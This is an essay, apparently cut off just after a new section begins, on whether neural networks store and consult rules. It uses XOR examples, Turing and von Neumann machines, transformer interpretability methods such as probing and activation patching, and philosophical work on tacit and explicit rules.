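# Whether neural networks store and execute rules

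## Programs, data and the parts of a neural network

A neural network is a computing system made of many simple units with numerical connections between them. Each unit adds up the signals that reach it, applies a simple function to the total and passes the result on. A training procedure adjusts the strengths of the connections, a little at a time, until the outputs are correct, and nobody writes down the steps for doing the task. A conventional computer follows instructions that a programmer writes. It keeps them in memory, and a separate mechanism fetches them and carries them out.

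The question of whether networks also contain stored rules, and something that acts on them, began as a question about the mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* article describes the classical view that thinking resembles a digital computer producing strings of symbols by following a program. Connectionists hold that information is stored non-symbolically in the strengths of a network's connections. Some of them see no conflict between the two views, because they think the brain's network implements a symbolic processor at a higher level of description. Others think symbolic processing was a bad guess about how the mind works.

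The question has since become practical, because researchers now examine the internals of large language models, the networks behind chatbots, and report finding "algorithms" and "programs" there. Judging these claims requires some idea of what a stored rule would look like, and we can start with a very small example.

### One function, built three ways

Exclusive or (XOR) is a function that takes two bits and outputs 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same.

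The simplest way to build it is a lookup table.

| First bit | Second bit | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

To use the table, a mechanism finds the row that matches the input and copies out its last entry. No part of the table represents "differ". The rows are independent, so changing the last answer to 1 would leave the other three unchanged. The table also grows rapidly as the inputs get longer. Comparing two 40-digit binary numbers this way would require 2⁸⁰ rows, about a million billion billion.

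A program does better. Suppose a machine has numbered memory cells and one working register, the accumulator, and that cells 1 to 7 hold these orders:

1. Copy the first bit into the accumulator.
2. Subtract the second bit from it.
3. If the accumulator holds zero, go to cell 6.
4. Output 1.
5. Stop.
6. Output 0.
7. Stop.

To run, the list needs an interpreter, a process that reads a stored instruction and carries it out. Given the bits 1 and 0, the interpreter subtracts, gets 1, does not jump at cell 3, and outputs 1 at cell 4. Given 1 and 1, it gets 0, jumps to cell 6 and outputs 0. Swapping the contents of cells 4 and 6 makes the same interpreter output 1 when the bits agree. If the cells are wide enough, the same seven instructions also compare 40-digit numbers.

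The third version is a network of threshold units. Write step(z) for the function that gives 1 when z is above zero and 0 otherwise. Two "hidden" units look at the inputs x₁ and x₂, and an output unit looks at the hidden ones:

`h₁ = step(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5)`

`h₂ = step(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5)`

`out = step(h₁ − h₂ − 0.5)`

| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ − h₂ − 0.5 | out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
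| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |

The first hidden unit turns on when at least one bit is 1, and the second turns on only when both are. The output unit turns on when the first is on and the second is off, which happens exactly when the bits differ.

The network needs its hidden units because a single unit, step(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ − t), cannot compute exclusive-or. To stay silent on 0, 0, the unit needs t to be at least zero. To fire on 1, 0 and on 0, 1, it needs w₁ and w₂ each to exceed t. But then their sum also exceeds t, so the unit fires on 1, 1, where it should be silent. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert made this limitation famous in 1969, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* article describes how it helped to reduce funding for network research for over a decade.

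So where is the rule in each version? In the program it sits in cells 1 to 7, and one can point to the thing that reads it. In the table a mechanism does read a stored item, but the item is an answer. The network is the awkward case. Nine numbers, six connection strengths and three thresholds, fix everything it does, and they can be exchanged much as the orders can: reverse the signs of the output unit's two strengths and its threshold, and the network outputs 1 when the bits agree. Yet no unit fetches these numbers and decodes them. They are simply how strongly each unit responds to the others. (A digital computer that simulates the network does fetch them from memory, which is one reason why people disagree about what in a network to call the program.)

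Nor does the behaviour reveal what goes on inside. Here is another network for the same function:

`h₁ = step(x₁ − x₂ − 0.5)`

`h₂ = step(x₂ − x₁ − 0.5)`

`out = step(h₁ + h₂ − 0.5)`

Its hidden units respond to "first but not second" and "second but not first". It gives the same output as the earlier network, the program and the table on all four inputs. Someone who saw only inputs and outputs could tell that all four systems conform to the rule, but not whether any of them consults it.

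### Machines that read descriptions of machines

The arrangement with numbered cells is a simplified version of the stored-program computer. In *Preliminary discussion of the logical design of an electronic computing instrument*, a 1946 report for the US Army, Burks, Goldstine and von Neumann start from a contrast that is relevant to neural networks. A special-purpose machine has its instructions built into its structure. An all-purpose machine must be able to carry out any computation that can be expressed numerically, so it needs one part to store instructions and another, which they named the control, to execute them.

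Their planned memory held 4,096 words of 40 binary digits. Each order took up half a word, with twelve digits for a memory location and the rest for an operation. A counter held the location of the next pair of orders. The control fetched the word at that location, added one to the counter, executed the two orders in turn, and began again. Engineers now call this the fetch–decode–execute cycle. A "conditional transfer" order could put a different number into the counter, depending on the sign of an earlier result, and so send the control to another part of the program.

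Orders and ordinary numbers were stored in the same memory. A string of 40 digits acted as a pair of orders when the counter directed the control to it, and as a number when an addition order referred to it. Burks and colleagues used this to let a program compute a memory location and write it into one of its own orders, so that the same sequence could run on data stored elsewhere. Whether an item is program or data here depends on what the rest of the machine does with it.

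Some of the rules in such a machine are in its wiring rather than its store. The designers noted that they could leave out the multiplication circuit and have a program multiply by repeated addition, in which case the machine would multiply by reading orders. The control's routine is also wired in, and philosophers have used this fact to dispute whether even classical machines need explicit rules.

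Ten years earlier, Turing (1936) had given the distinction its mathematical form in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*. A Turing machine has a finite number of internal states and a tape divided into squares, one of which it scans at a time. For each state and scanned symbol, a table determines what the machine prints or erases, which way it moves, and which state it enters next. Turing's first example needs only four states to print 0 and 1 alternately for ever. The table is Turing's description of the machine, and the machine contains no copy of it. Similarly, the three equations that describe the two-bit network are not stored in the network.

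Turing then showed how to write any such table as a string of letters. State number i becomes D followed by i letters A, and symbol number j becomes D followed by j letters C. The first line of the alternating machine, "in state 1, on a blank square, print 0, move right, enter state 2", becomes DADDCRDAA, where DA is the state, D the blank, DC the 0, R the move and DAA the new state. The universal machine starts with such a string on its tape and computes whatever the machine it describes would have computed. Turing arrived at this design by imagining a machine with the rules of another written inside it, which it refers to at every step, and then regarding those rules as "capable of being taken out and exchanged for others".

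That phrase gives a workable way to identify a rule store. The universal machine's own table never changes, but changing the description on its tape makes the machine behave as the new description specifies.

A network of threshold units could contain an interpreter and a store of rules. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts showed in 1943 that such networks can perform logical calculations, and they proposed that a suitable network, given an endless tape and a device to read and write it, could compute anything a Turing machine can. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their work was a major inspiration for von Neumann's. Whether training ever produces a network with an interpreter and stored rules depends on what the parts of present-day networks do.

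### Weights, activations and the transformer

The nine fixed numbers of the two-bit network are its weights. (Many authors call the thresholds "biases" and count only the connection strengths as weights; here "weights" includes both.) The values that h₁, h₂ and the output take on a given input are its activations. Training sets the weights. In the usual procedure, backpropagation, they start at random values. The training program then repeatedly compares the network's output with the desired one and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would shrink the error. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the network computes new activations for each input.

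Most language models are transformers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of interpretability research, give the standard account of how one works. The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a list of numbers, a vector. This vector is the start of the residual stream, a running vector at each position of the text. Every layer reads the stream and adds to it, first through attention and then through a block called an MLP (for multi-layer perceptron):

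`h′ = h + Attention(h)`

`h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)`

Apart from some rescaling steps, the stream at any depth is the original token vector plus the outputs of all earlier components. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a score, or logit, for each possible next token.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) compares the residual stream to a shared memory in which different modules store and retrieve information. The comparison is partly right, but it can mislead readers who picture a conventional computer's memory, because the stream has no numbered cells. A component writes by adding a vector to what is already there, and another component reads whatever its weights respond to.

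The MLP layer is the part most like the two-bit network. It treats each position separately and computes

`W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂`

where W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, b₁ and b₂ are further weights that act as thresholds, and σ is a simple function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. XOR fits this form easily. Let one hidden unit compute ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and the other ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), and subtract twice the second from the first. The results for the four inputs are 0, 1, 1 and 0.

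Attention moves information between positions. Each attention head has its own weights, with which it makes three vectors from the residual stream at every position: a query q, a key k and a value v. The head compares the query at position t with the key at each position s, and turns the matches into proportions that add up to one:

`A(t, s) = exp(qₜ · kₛ / √d) / Σᵤ exp(qₜ · kᵤ / √d)`

In this formula, d is the number of entries in each query or key vector, the dot means multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding the products, and the sum runs over all the positions u that the head can attend to. The formula applies the softmax function to the scaled match scores. The head then mixes the values in the resulting proportions, multiplies the mixture by another table of weights and adds the result to the stream at t. If there are three positions with scaled match scores of 2, 0 and 0,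 the first gets about 79 per cent of the attention and the others about 11 per cent each. If the first score rises to 5, that position gets nearly 99 per cent. The more one score exceeds the others, the closer the head comes to fetching a single value instead of blending several.

Every connection strength in the two-bit network is a weight, but the proportions A in a transformer are activations. The model computes anew, for each text, how strongly one position will influence another. This difference matters when searching for rules.

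Transformers can also do a new task from examples or instructions in the prompt, with no change to their weights. Researchers call this in-context learning, and older networks had no real counterpart to it. For example, a current language model given the lines "0 1 → 1", "1 1 → 0" and "0 0 → 0", then "1 0 →", will continue with 1. The instruction "output 1 if the bits differ" can replace the examples. Part of the mechanism is known for simple cases. In the sequence A B C A B, one attention head writes information about each token into the position after it, so the position of C carries a trace of B. A later head, called an induction head, uses this trace to find C and copy it as the next token. Barez and colleagues cite ablation experiments that support this account in small attention-only models, and describe the mechanism in larger models as more complex. This kind of copying can continue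 a repeated sequence, but it would not supply the answer for "1 0", which is not among the examples.

In-context learning is the most obvious place to look for a stored rule, because the input clearly contains something like one, just as the tape of Turing's universal machine contains a description of another machine. The universal machine reads that description and carries out the steps it specifies. Experiments are needed to determine whether the model uses the rule in its input the same way.

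### Probing, ablation and patching

Three methods do most of the work, and the two-bit network is small enough to show what each can and cannot establish.

A probe is a small classifier, often a linear one, trained to predict a property from a network's activations. On h₁ and h₂, a linear probe for "the bits differ" succeeds perfectly, since h₁ − h₂ is the answer. A probe for the first bit fails, because the inputs 0, 1 and 1, 0 produce the same hidden activations. If we add a third hidden unit that copies the first bit, but set the strength of its connection to the output to zero, the probe for the first bit becomes perfect even though the network doesn't use that unit. High accuracy therefore shows that a classifier can extract the information, but not that the network uses it.

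A powerful probe may compute a property itself instead of finding it in the representation. A probe with its own hidden layer, trained on the raw inputs x₁ and x₂, can learn to predict whether the bits differ because the probe itself computes XOR. Barez and colleagues distinguish between what can be computed from a representation and what the representation encodes. As a safeguard, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed in 2019 training the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels and subtracting its accuracy on them from its accuracy on the real task. Low accuracy is little evidence that the information is missing, because the probe may be too weak to find it. For example, a linear probe on the raw inputs cannot compute XOR, for the same reason that a single threshold unit cannot.

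Ablation removes or neutralises a component to see what depends on it. If h₂ is set to zero, the network outputs 1 whenever at least one bit is 1, so it is wrong only on 1, 1. If h₁ is set to zero, the output is always 0, which is wrong on 0, 1 and on 1, 0. Researchers often prefer to substitute the component's average activation, because zero has no special meaning inside a network. The average of h₁ over the four inputs is 0.75. If h₁ is fixed at that value, the network gets 0, 1 and 1, 0 right but fails on 0, 0. The inputs h₁ seems to be needed for therefore depend on which of these two reasonable methods is used.

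Ablation can show that a behaviour depends on a component, given a particular replacement for it. It is weaker evidence that a component is unimportant, because language models have backup components that become active when others fail. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) cites a measurement in which the backups restored about 70 per cent of the lost effect, so removing an important component can change the behaviour only slightly.

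Activation patching is more selective than ablation. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, a researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" and overwrites some of them, such as the output of one MLP layer, with the saved ones. If the score for "Paris" rises and the score for "Rome" falls, that layer carries information about which landmark the prompt names. Both prompts are English sentences about a building's location, so the patch leaves those features intact, whereas an ablation would disturb them too.

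Activation patching can copy activations from a clean run into a corrupted one, to test whether they suffice to restore the behaviour, or from the corrupted run into the clean one, to test whether the behaviour needs them. The two tests can give different results. If a component fires only when A and B are both right, restoring A alone does not restore the behaviour, but corrupting A alone breaks it. If either A or B is enough, restoring A alone restores the behaviour, and corrupting A alone does not break it.

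The result of a patch also depends on the pair of inputs. In a run on 1, 1, patching in h₂ from a run on 0, 1 changes the output from 0 to 1, and patching in h₁ does nothing. In a run on 0, 0, patching in h₁ from the same source changes the output, and patching in h₂ does nothing. Both results are correct, and each concerns only the difference between its two inputs. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested models of up to 6 billion parameters and found that changing the metric or the way the prompt was corrupted could also lead to a different interpretation.

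A deeper worry is that a patch can put a network into a state it never enters by itself. If h₂ is copied from a run on 1, 1 into a run on 0, 0, then h₂ signals that both bits are 1 while h₁ signals that neither is, a combination that no input produces. In this network the output stays at 0, so the mismatch is harmless. Grant and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that such states are common across a wide range of intervention methods. Some are harmless, but others may activate hidden pathways, so that the patch produces the expected behaviour by a route the network does not otherwise use. The two cases are hard to tell apart because, as *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out, nobody knows beforehand which interventions in a real network succeed for the right reason.

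Even a faultless patch does not settle whether a network stores rules. In the seven-cell program, overwriting the accumulator in the middle of a run changes one answer, while swapping cells 4 and 6 changes every answer from then on, because the interpreter will read those cells again. Both interventions change the output, but only the swap changes a rule. In a trained network, nobody has labelled the cells, and there may be no cells to label, so a changed output does not show whether any part of the network holds a rule that another part reads.

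## Saying which claim is meant: conforming to a rule, embodying it or consulting it

"The network uses the rule for addition" can mean three different things. It can mean only that the network's answers match the rule, whatever produces them. This is rule conformity. It can mean that all the answers the rule covers share a single cause inside the network, although no item spells the rule out. Philosophers call this a tacit rule. Or it can mean that the rule is explicit: the network contains an item that encodes it, and some process reads that item and acts on it.

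Linguists faced the same ambiguity when they said that speakers "internalise" the rules of grammar. Pylyshyn (1988), in *Rules and Representations*, asked what would make such a statement true. On the weakest reading, only the combined output of the rules matters, so a set of 40 rules and a set of 30 that produce the same sentences are equivalent descriptions of the speaker. On a stronger reading, each rule corresponds to something in the speaker, so the two sets describe physically different systems. On the strongest, the symbols within each rule and their arrangement also correspond to something physical, so the rule is in effect written down inside the speaker. The choice of reading matters because a system can conform to rules without consulting them, as a planet does when it follows the rules astronomers use to describe its motion.

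### Why behaviour fits many rules

Saul Kripke gave the best-known demonstration that behaviour underdetermines rules, in the 1982 book *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language*. Imagine someone who has done many additions, but never with a number as large as 57. Kripke defined a strange operation called "quus":

`x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57`

`x quus y = 5, otherwise`

Every answer the person has ever given fits both "plus" and "quus". The two differ only on a new problem such as 68 and 57, where plus gives 125 and quus gives 5. Kripke's sceptic asks what fact about the person made it true that they were adding all along. Their past answers cannot be that fact. An instruction they once learned, such as "put the two heaps together and count", cannot be it either, because their past use of "count" fits a deviant rule just as well.

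The two exclusive-or networks described earlier are a small example of this. On bits, "the total is about one" and "the inputs are more than a half apart" are true of the same pairs, so the networks agree on all four pairs and no test with bits can show which description is better. But given the inputs 2 and 0, the network that adds its inputs turns on both hidden units and outputs 0, while the network that compares them outputs 1.

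A researcher studying a network is better off than Kripke's sceptic in one respect, because the weights determine an output for every possible input and the researcher can check what it is. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, gives the example of a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs. Its answers may fit a rule about pointy and floppy ears and a rule about slitted and round pupils equally well. A picture of a dog with floppy ears and slitted pupils would show which rule the answers fit. Such tests eliminate only the alternatives someone has thought of, and the remaining rule is still a description of the network's behaviour.

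Another part of the puzzle remains however many tests we run. Kripke considered the reply that the function a machine computes, at least, is determinate, and objected that real machines break down. To call an output a malfunction, we need to know what the machine should have done, and for a pocket calculator the designer's intentions tell us. Nobody wrote down the steps for a trained network. If it adds correctly up to twenty digits and then goes wrong, we can describe it as adding with errors on long numbers, or as perfectly computing a function that agrees with addition up to twenty digits. A useful claim of conformity therefore states a range of inputs and an error rate, such as "It adds numbers of up to twenty digits with 99.9 per cent accuracy". Nothing we learn about the network's internal workings could overturn that claim.

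### A hundred sentences and twenty causes

W. V. Quine raised a similar problem for Noam Chomsky in 1970. Speakers cannot state most of the rules of their grammar, and several sets of rules fit what they say, so Quine asked what could make one of those sets the one that guides them. Gareth Evans answered in 1981, using a tiny language as his example.

The language has ten names (a, b, c and so on) and ten predicates (F, G, H and so on). Any name can combine with any predicate, so there are 100 sentences. One theory of the language has 100 clauses, one per sentence. For example, "Fa" means that John is bald, "Fb" means that Harry is bald, and "Ga" means that John is happy. Another theory has 20 clauses, one for each name and each predicate, or 21 if we add a clause about how names and predicates combine. For example, "a" refers to John, and "F" applies to bald things. The two theories give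 every sentence the same meaning, so nothing a fluent speaker says will favour one over the other.

Evans proposed that the difference is causal. A speaker tacitly knows the clause for "a" if a single state of the speaker explains their reactions to all ten sentences that contain "a". Someone who learned the language from a phrase book would have 100 separate states, each explaining their reaction to one sentence. Interventions on these states can distinguish the two kinds of speaker.

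| Intervention | Speaker with 100 separate states | Speaker with twenty shared states |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy one state | Loses one sentence | Loses ten sentences, all with the same name or predicate |
| Alter one state, so that "a" now refers to Harry | Changes the meaning of one sentence | Changes the meaning of all ten sentences with "a" |
| Teach one sentence that has a new name and a familiar predicate | Gains one sentence | Gains ten sentences |

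The same method can detect the twenty-first clause. If one state combines names with predicates, destroying it removes all 100 sentences.

Evans thought that a causal explanation of comprehension would be decisive and that, until we had one, patterns of learning and loss could serve as evidence. But patterns of loss can mislead. If the phrase-book speaker's ten states for "a" happen to lie side by side, one injury can destroy them all and look like damage to a shared state. If the other speaker has a backup of the shared state for "a", destroying the original causes no loss. Both problems arise in trained networks, because one component can serve several purposes and other components have backups.

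### Davies's conditions and Budding's case for language models

Martin Davies, who had developed Evans's account, asked in 1990 whether connectionist networks could have tacit knowledge of rules. He set three conditions, which Budding explains with a toy network that completes sentences about landmarks with "Paris" or "Berlin".

Davies called the simplest condition semantic description: the network's inputs and outputs must mean something. Sentences about landmarks do.

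The main condition for embodying a rule is causal systematicity. Input–output pairs that share a pattern in meaning must also share a cause, which Davies calls a "causal common factor". One mechanism should produce the answers to all the prompts about the Eiffel Tower, and another the answers to all those about the Brandenburg Gate. A network that memorised every prompt separately would fail this condition even if all its answers were right.

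The remaining condition, syntactic structure (in a sense unrelated to grammar), is that inputs with similar meanings must share a physical property that determines how the network processes them. For example, one unit might be active whenever the prompt is about the Eiffel Tower. Without a shared property, a common mechanism would have nothing to respond to.

Davies thought that networks with distributed representations fail here. In such a network, each concept is a pattern over many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns. His argument relies on an example from Smolensky's *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988). To find a network's representation of coffee, we might subtract its pattern for a cup without coffee from its pattern for a cup with coffee. If the units stand for features such as "hot liquid", "burnt odour" and "brown liquid contacting porcelain", the remainder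 represents coffee as it is in a cup. If we start from a can of coffee, or a man with coffee, the remainder is different. No single pattern is present whenever the network represents coffee, so Davies concluded that no single cause can handle all the inputs about coffee.

Smolensky drew a milder conclusion from the same example. The various coffee patterns have a family resemblance, and their shared features give them similar effects. Patterns that are only approximately the same can therefore function almost as a repeated symbol would. Budding similarly relaxes Davies's condition for language models, requiring only that the model place inputs with similar meanings close together in its vector space.

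A transformer more than meets this relaxed condition in one respect. A token starts with the same vector in every prompt, apart from the position information that some models add, so all prompts that contain "Eiffel Tower" share an exact physical property at the input. Davies's difficulty still applies when a prompt refers to the tower in other words, and in the deeper layers, where context has altered the vectors.

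In another respect, the relaxed condition is too weak. A system could store a hundred example prompts with their answers and give each new prompt the answer of the nearest stored one. It would treat similar inputs alike, yet each stored example would be a separate cause. Closeness therefore cannot replace evidence of a common cause, and the case for tacit rules depends on whether anyone has found such a cause.

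Budding looks for that evidence in an experiment by Kevin Meng and colleagues, who edited the weights of an MLP layer to change where a model located the Eiffel Tower. After the edit, the model mostly gave the new answer to paraphrased prompts, and its answers about unrelated facts mostly stayed the same. Budding reads this as preliminary evidence that the edited part is a causal common factor.

### What changing one fact can show

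This result doesn't establish that many inferences have one common cause. In Evans's language, "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" would be one of the hundred sentences, and its paraphrases would be the same sentence in other words. The phrase-book speaker could also recognise a sentence in several wordings, and altering the state for that sentence would change the response to all of them. Success with paraphrases is good evidence that the model has something more general than memorised strings of words, but it doesn't settle whether the model's knowledge resembles the hundred states or the twenty.

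Editing one fact and checking whether related facts change would be more informative. Suppose a researcher changed which country the model assigns to Paris. If the model derives a landmark's country from its city, it should also assign the Eiffel Tower, the Louvre and Notre-Dame to the new country. If it stores each landmark's country separately, it should still place all three in France.

Budding mentions one effect that goes beyond paraphrase. After an edit that changed the tower's location to Berlin, the model wrote that one passes the Brandenburg Gate on the way there. Some later step evidently used the new location, but a loose association between the tower and things related to Berlin would produce the same sentence. A better test would be a question that association doesn't help answer, such as whether the tower is in the same city as the Louvre, where the edit should change the answer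 from "yes" to "no".

Edits are also problematic as evidence because an edit can create the common cause it seems to reveal. Suppose a network has ten unconnected memories, one for each way of asking where the tower is. A researcher adds a strong new component that pushes the output towards "Rome" whenever the prompt mentions the tower. All ten answers change together, but their common cause is the component the researcher added. Budding acknowledges a related finding by Peter Hase and colleagues, that edits in other layers work about as well as edits where the fact appeared to be. When an edit works in the wrong place, its success is weak evidence of how the network produced its answers before. Disabling an existing part is a cleaner test, provided the researcher also checks for backups.

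I would therefore split Budding's conclusion in two.

 

Budding is right that Davies's general reason for thinking that networks cannot have tacit rules does not apply to transformers. The case that transformers do have tacit knowledge is weaker, and Budding also calls it preliminary. The evidence supports tacit knowledge of single facts in an early language model, but a claim that a network embodies a general rule, such as addition, needs a broader experiment.

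### Rules as approximate descriptions

A rule can also describe a network well without corresponding to any one cause inside it. Smolensky takes this view of most skilled behaviour. Each connection in a network acts as a soft constraint. A positive weight from one unit to another means roughly "if this unit is active, that one should be too", but other connections can outweigh it. Unlike a hard rule, which has consequences by itself, soft constraints have consequences only in combination. Exact laws hold for the units and weights, while rules stated in everyday concepts only approximate the network's behaviour, as Newtonian mechanics approximates quantum mechanics.

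Smolensky's main example is a network that answers questions about a simple electric circuit, such as what happens to the voltages when a resistance goes up. Its makers set the connections by hand instead of training them. One group of units represents whether each quantity has risen, fallen or stayed the same. Each unit in another group, called a knowledge atom, stands for a combination that the laws of circuits permit. Under Ohm's law, for example, voltage equals current times resistance. These three quantities can rise, fall or stay the same in 27 combinations, and the law permits 13 of them, including "current the same, resistance up, voltage up". The network's knowledge of Ohm's law is spread over the atoms for the permitted combinations, and no unit stands for the law itself.

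To answer a question, the network updates its units hundreds of times, and groups of units gradually settle on parts of the solution in essentially the same order as a conventional program that derives the answer rule by rule. Given a well-posed question and unlimited time, the network provably gets the right answer. "It's as though the model had those laws written down inside it," Smolensky writes. The resemblance ends when the network is given contradictory information, because it then satisfies as many constraints as it can, even if that means violating Ohm's law. Its answers also get gradually worse as it is given less time.

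By Evans's test, this network clearly has no single cause that corresponds to Ohm's law, although it conforms to the law under good conditions. Removing one knowledge atom would weaken its handling of one permitted combination and leave the other twelve in place. The network is built more like a lookup table whose rows all influence the answer at once.

A network that is mostly right and sometimes wrong could fit either Smolensky's picture or the "rogue" model that *Connectionism, competence, and explanation* (1990) contrasts with it. A rogue network has two systems, or two aspects of one system, one of which does embody the rule. Ablation should distinguish the two kinds of network, because removing the interfering parts of a rogue network should leave a part that follows the rule more exactly than the whole did. The rogue case is a practical possibility in transformers, where many components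 add to the same residual stream and a precise one may sit among imprecise ones.

### The dispute over representations without rules

Starting in 1988, the philosophers Terry Horgan and John Tienson defended a bolder position, that thinking might involve sentence-like representations without strict rules for getting from one to the next. They counted any instruction in a program as a rule, whether it was explicit or built into the hardware.

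Aizawa (1994), in *Representations without Rules, Connectionism and the Syntactic Argument*, explains what "strict" means here with the generalisation that someone who wants a beer, and believes there is one in the refrigerator, will go to the refrigerator. A stroke or a falling jumbo jet might prevent this, but every psychological law has non-psychological exceptions like these. There are also psychological exceptions, since the person may be enjoying the conversation, dieting, or afraid that someone has wired a bomb to the refrigerator. On the traditional view, research could in principle list all the psychological exceptions and build them into the law, which would then be strict because only non-psychological exceptions would remain. Horgan and Tienson thought that the list has no end, so the laws of thought can't be made strict and are always "soft". Their favourite example was a basketball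 player deciding whether to pass or shoot, who may take account of everyone's position, speed and form, the time left and much else.

The "syntactic argument" is an objection that Horgan and Tienson anticipated and that Aizawa defends. Exact equations determine what the units in a network do. If representations are patterns of activation, there must also be a dictionary that gives the meaning of each pattern. Together, the equations and the dictionary yield exact rules about the representations. Aizawa's example has two input units and two output units:

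| Input pattern | Meaning | Output pattern | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | No dog | 00 | Do not flee |
| 01 | Dog on the right | 11 | Flee |
| 10 | Dog on the left | 11 | Flee |
| 11 | Dogs on both sides | 11 | Flee |

Each row is a rule. If the dictionary translates each of the last three inputs as "a dog is present", the four rules reduce to two. Aizawa extends the method to larger networks, to networks that behave randomly, and to hidden layers, where each step between meaningful states gets its own set of rules. Without these intermediate steps, the argument would describe a chess player's mind as one enormous table from positions to moves.

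Horgan and Tienson replied that the representations may not determine the outcome. Two networks may both have learned to go from A to C and from B to D, where C and D are incompatible. Given A and B together, one may settle into C and the other into D because they began training from different weights. Aizawa answered that each network still does something definite, and that a rule can contain an "or". In the dog network, if the dictionary translates both 00 and 01 as "no dog", the rule becomes "if no dog is present, flee or do not flee". Aizawa counted this rule as strict, but no behaviour of the network could break it. The example therefore largely supports Horgan and Tienson, because the exact law that holds for the units is lost when their states are translated into meanings.

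Their other reply was that an exhaustive list of inputs and outputs is not a tractable set of rules. For prompts of just ten tokens, from a vocabulary of 50,000, the list would have about 10⁴⁷ lines. Aizawa points out that such a list is a legitimate computer program, and that even an intractable list would be strict. That is right, but the list's existence is little evidence of how a network works, because such a list exists for any network, including one that memorised everything and one that computes by a general method.

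Aizawa distinguishes between describing a device and governing it. A list of what a device does for each input describes it without any commitment about the mechanism, whereas a rule that governs a device helps cause what it does. The syntactic argument produces such a list. Aizawa maintains that the lines of the list nevertheless govern the network, and challenges opponents to explain how soft rules could govern it instead. That challenge poses a difficulty for Horgan and Tienson, but it does not identify a cause, and only an intervention could show that several lines of the list have a common cause.

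Marcello Guarini's 2001 reply to Aizawa gave functional and methodological reasons, drawn from the practice of cognitive modelling, against reading rules into networks in this way. Guarini's earlier dissertation, *Rules and Representations in the Classicism-Connectionism Debate* (1998), concluded that networks can have explicit rules but that we cannot understand them as implementing tacit ones. This sounds like the reverse of Budding's conclusion, though the two may not conflict, because Guarini defined "tacit rule" differently. Readers of this literature therefore have to check what each author means by "explicit" and "tacit".

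In *A nonclassical framework for cognitive science*, Horgan and Tienson (1994) base their positive account on the theory of dynamical systems. They replace the algorithm that a classical theory puts between the level of thoughts and the level of physical parts with a system whose state moves through a space of possibilities, somewhat as a ball rolls over a landscape. Whether a particular network works like that is an empirical question. The answer will depend on the dictionary as well as the equations, and one network can support more than one mechanistic explanation.

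### Rules that a process reads

An explicit rule takes more than a common cause. Pylyshyn requires a mapping that preserves the rule's structure. If the rule is "if A and B, then C", something physical must correspond to each of A, B and C, and physical relations must correspond to "and" and "if … then". A computer that executes stored code meets this requirement and also reads the code as it runs.

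Budding uses "explicit" more loosely in one passage, where a rule is explicit in a metaphysical sense if someone could in principle describe and interpret the structure that encodes it. By that definition, almost any successful analysis of a network would uncover an explicit rule. Requiring a process that reads the stored rule distinguishes a network that consults a rule from one whose weights produce its behavior directly.

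Pylyshyn emphasises flexibility as evidence that a system consults a stored rule or belief. Red and yellow appear to mix to orange whatever the viewer believes about colour. Pylyshyn regularly travelled to conferences, but a phone call saying that the meeting was cancelled would have kept him at home. Early vision works as if it assumed that light usually comes from above, but this assumption is fixed and plays no part in anything else, so there is no need to suppose that the visual system stores it explicitly. Sherlock Holmes does use his beliefs about a crime, and a new fact changes his conclusions in a way that makes sense given its content.

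This evidence has limits. It can show that a system represents something without showing that it represents the rule. In the case of grammar, Pylyshyn thought it likely that people explicitly represent the structure of a sentence while the rules that build the structure are part of the machinery. It was also possible to do it the other way: a colleague, Edward Stabler, had written a parser that looks up encoded grammatical principles. (Jerry Fodor and Pylyshyn argued in the same year that even classical machines can manage without explicit rules.)

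Smolensky treated most rules as approximations, but he also described how a network might consult one. The network stores a pattern of activity that encodes "if this condition holds, do that". When the condition arises, part of the pattern becomes active, and the network's memory fills in the rest. The machinery it uses to understand language then interprets the part about the action and carries it out. This process is slow and handles one rule at a time, but a new rule is quick to learn. Robert Hadley later built this last point into an argument about how people adopt rules. With practice, the weights come to produce the answer directly, before the network can retrieve the stored rule. The same correct behaviour can therefore depend on an explicit rule at first but not later.

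In 1988 nobody could build such a network. Language models now follow written instructions, though perhaps by a different mechanism.

An explicit rule can be replaced with another, like the description on the tape of Turing's universal machine. A researcher who alters the common cause behind a tacit rule may change every answer that rule covers, but has no code in which to write a different rule. In a system with explicit rules, destroying one stored item should remove one rule, while disabling the process that reads the items should stop every rule from working, even though the items are still there.

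| Claim | What a researcher must find | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Rule conformity | Answers that match the rule over a stated range, including inputs on which rival rules disagree | More mismatches within that range than the stated error rate allows |
| Tacit rule | One cause, present before any edit, whose removal or alteration affects all the answers the rule covers and few others | Separate causes for different answers that the rule covers |
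| Explicit rule | An item whose parts encode the parts of the rule, and a process that reads it and can carry out other rules in the same code | Behaviour that does not depend on the item, or the absence of any process that acts on what the item encodes |

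## Deciding what in a network is program and what is data

To find an explicit rule in a network, a researcher has to propose which part is the stored rule and which process reads it. In the computer that Burks and colleagues designed, the memory holds the instructions and the control unit reads them. A network has no parts labeled memory or control, and people use "program" to refer to at least three different parts of it.

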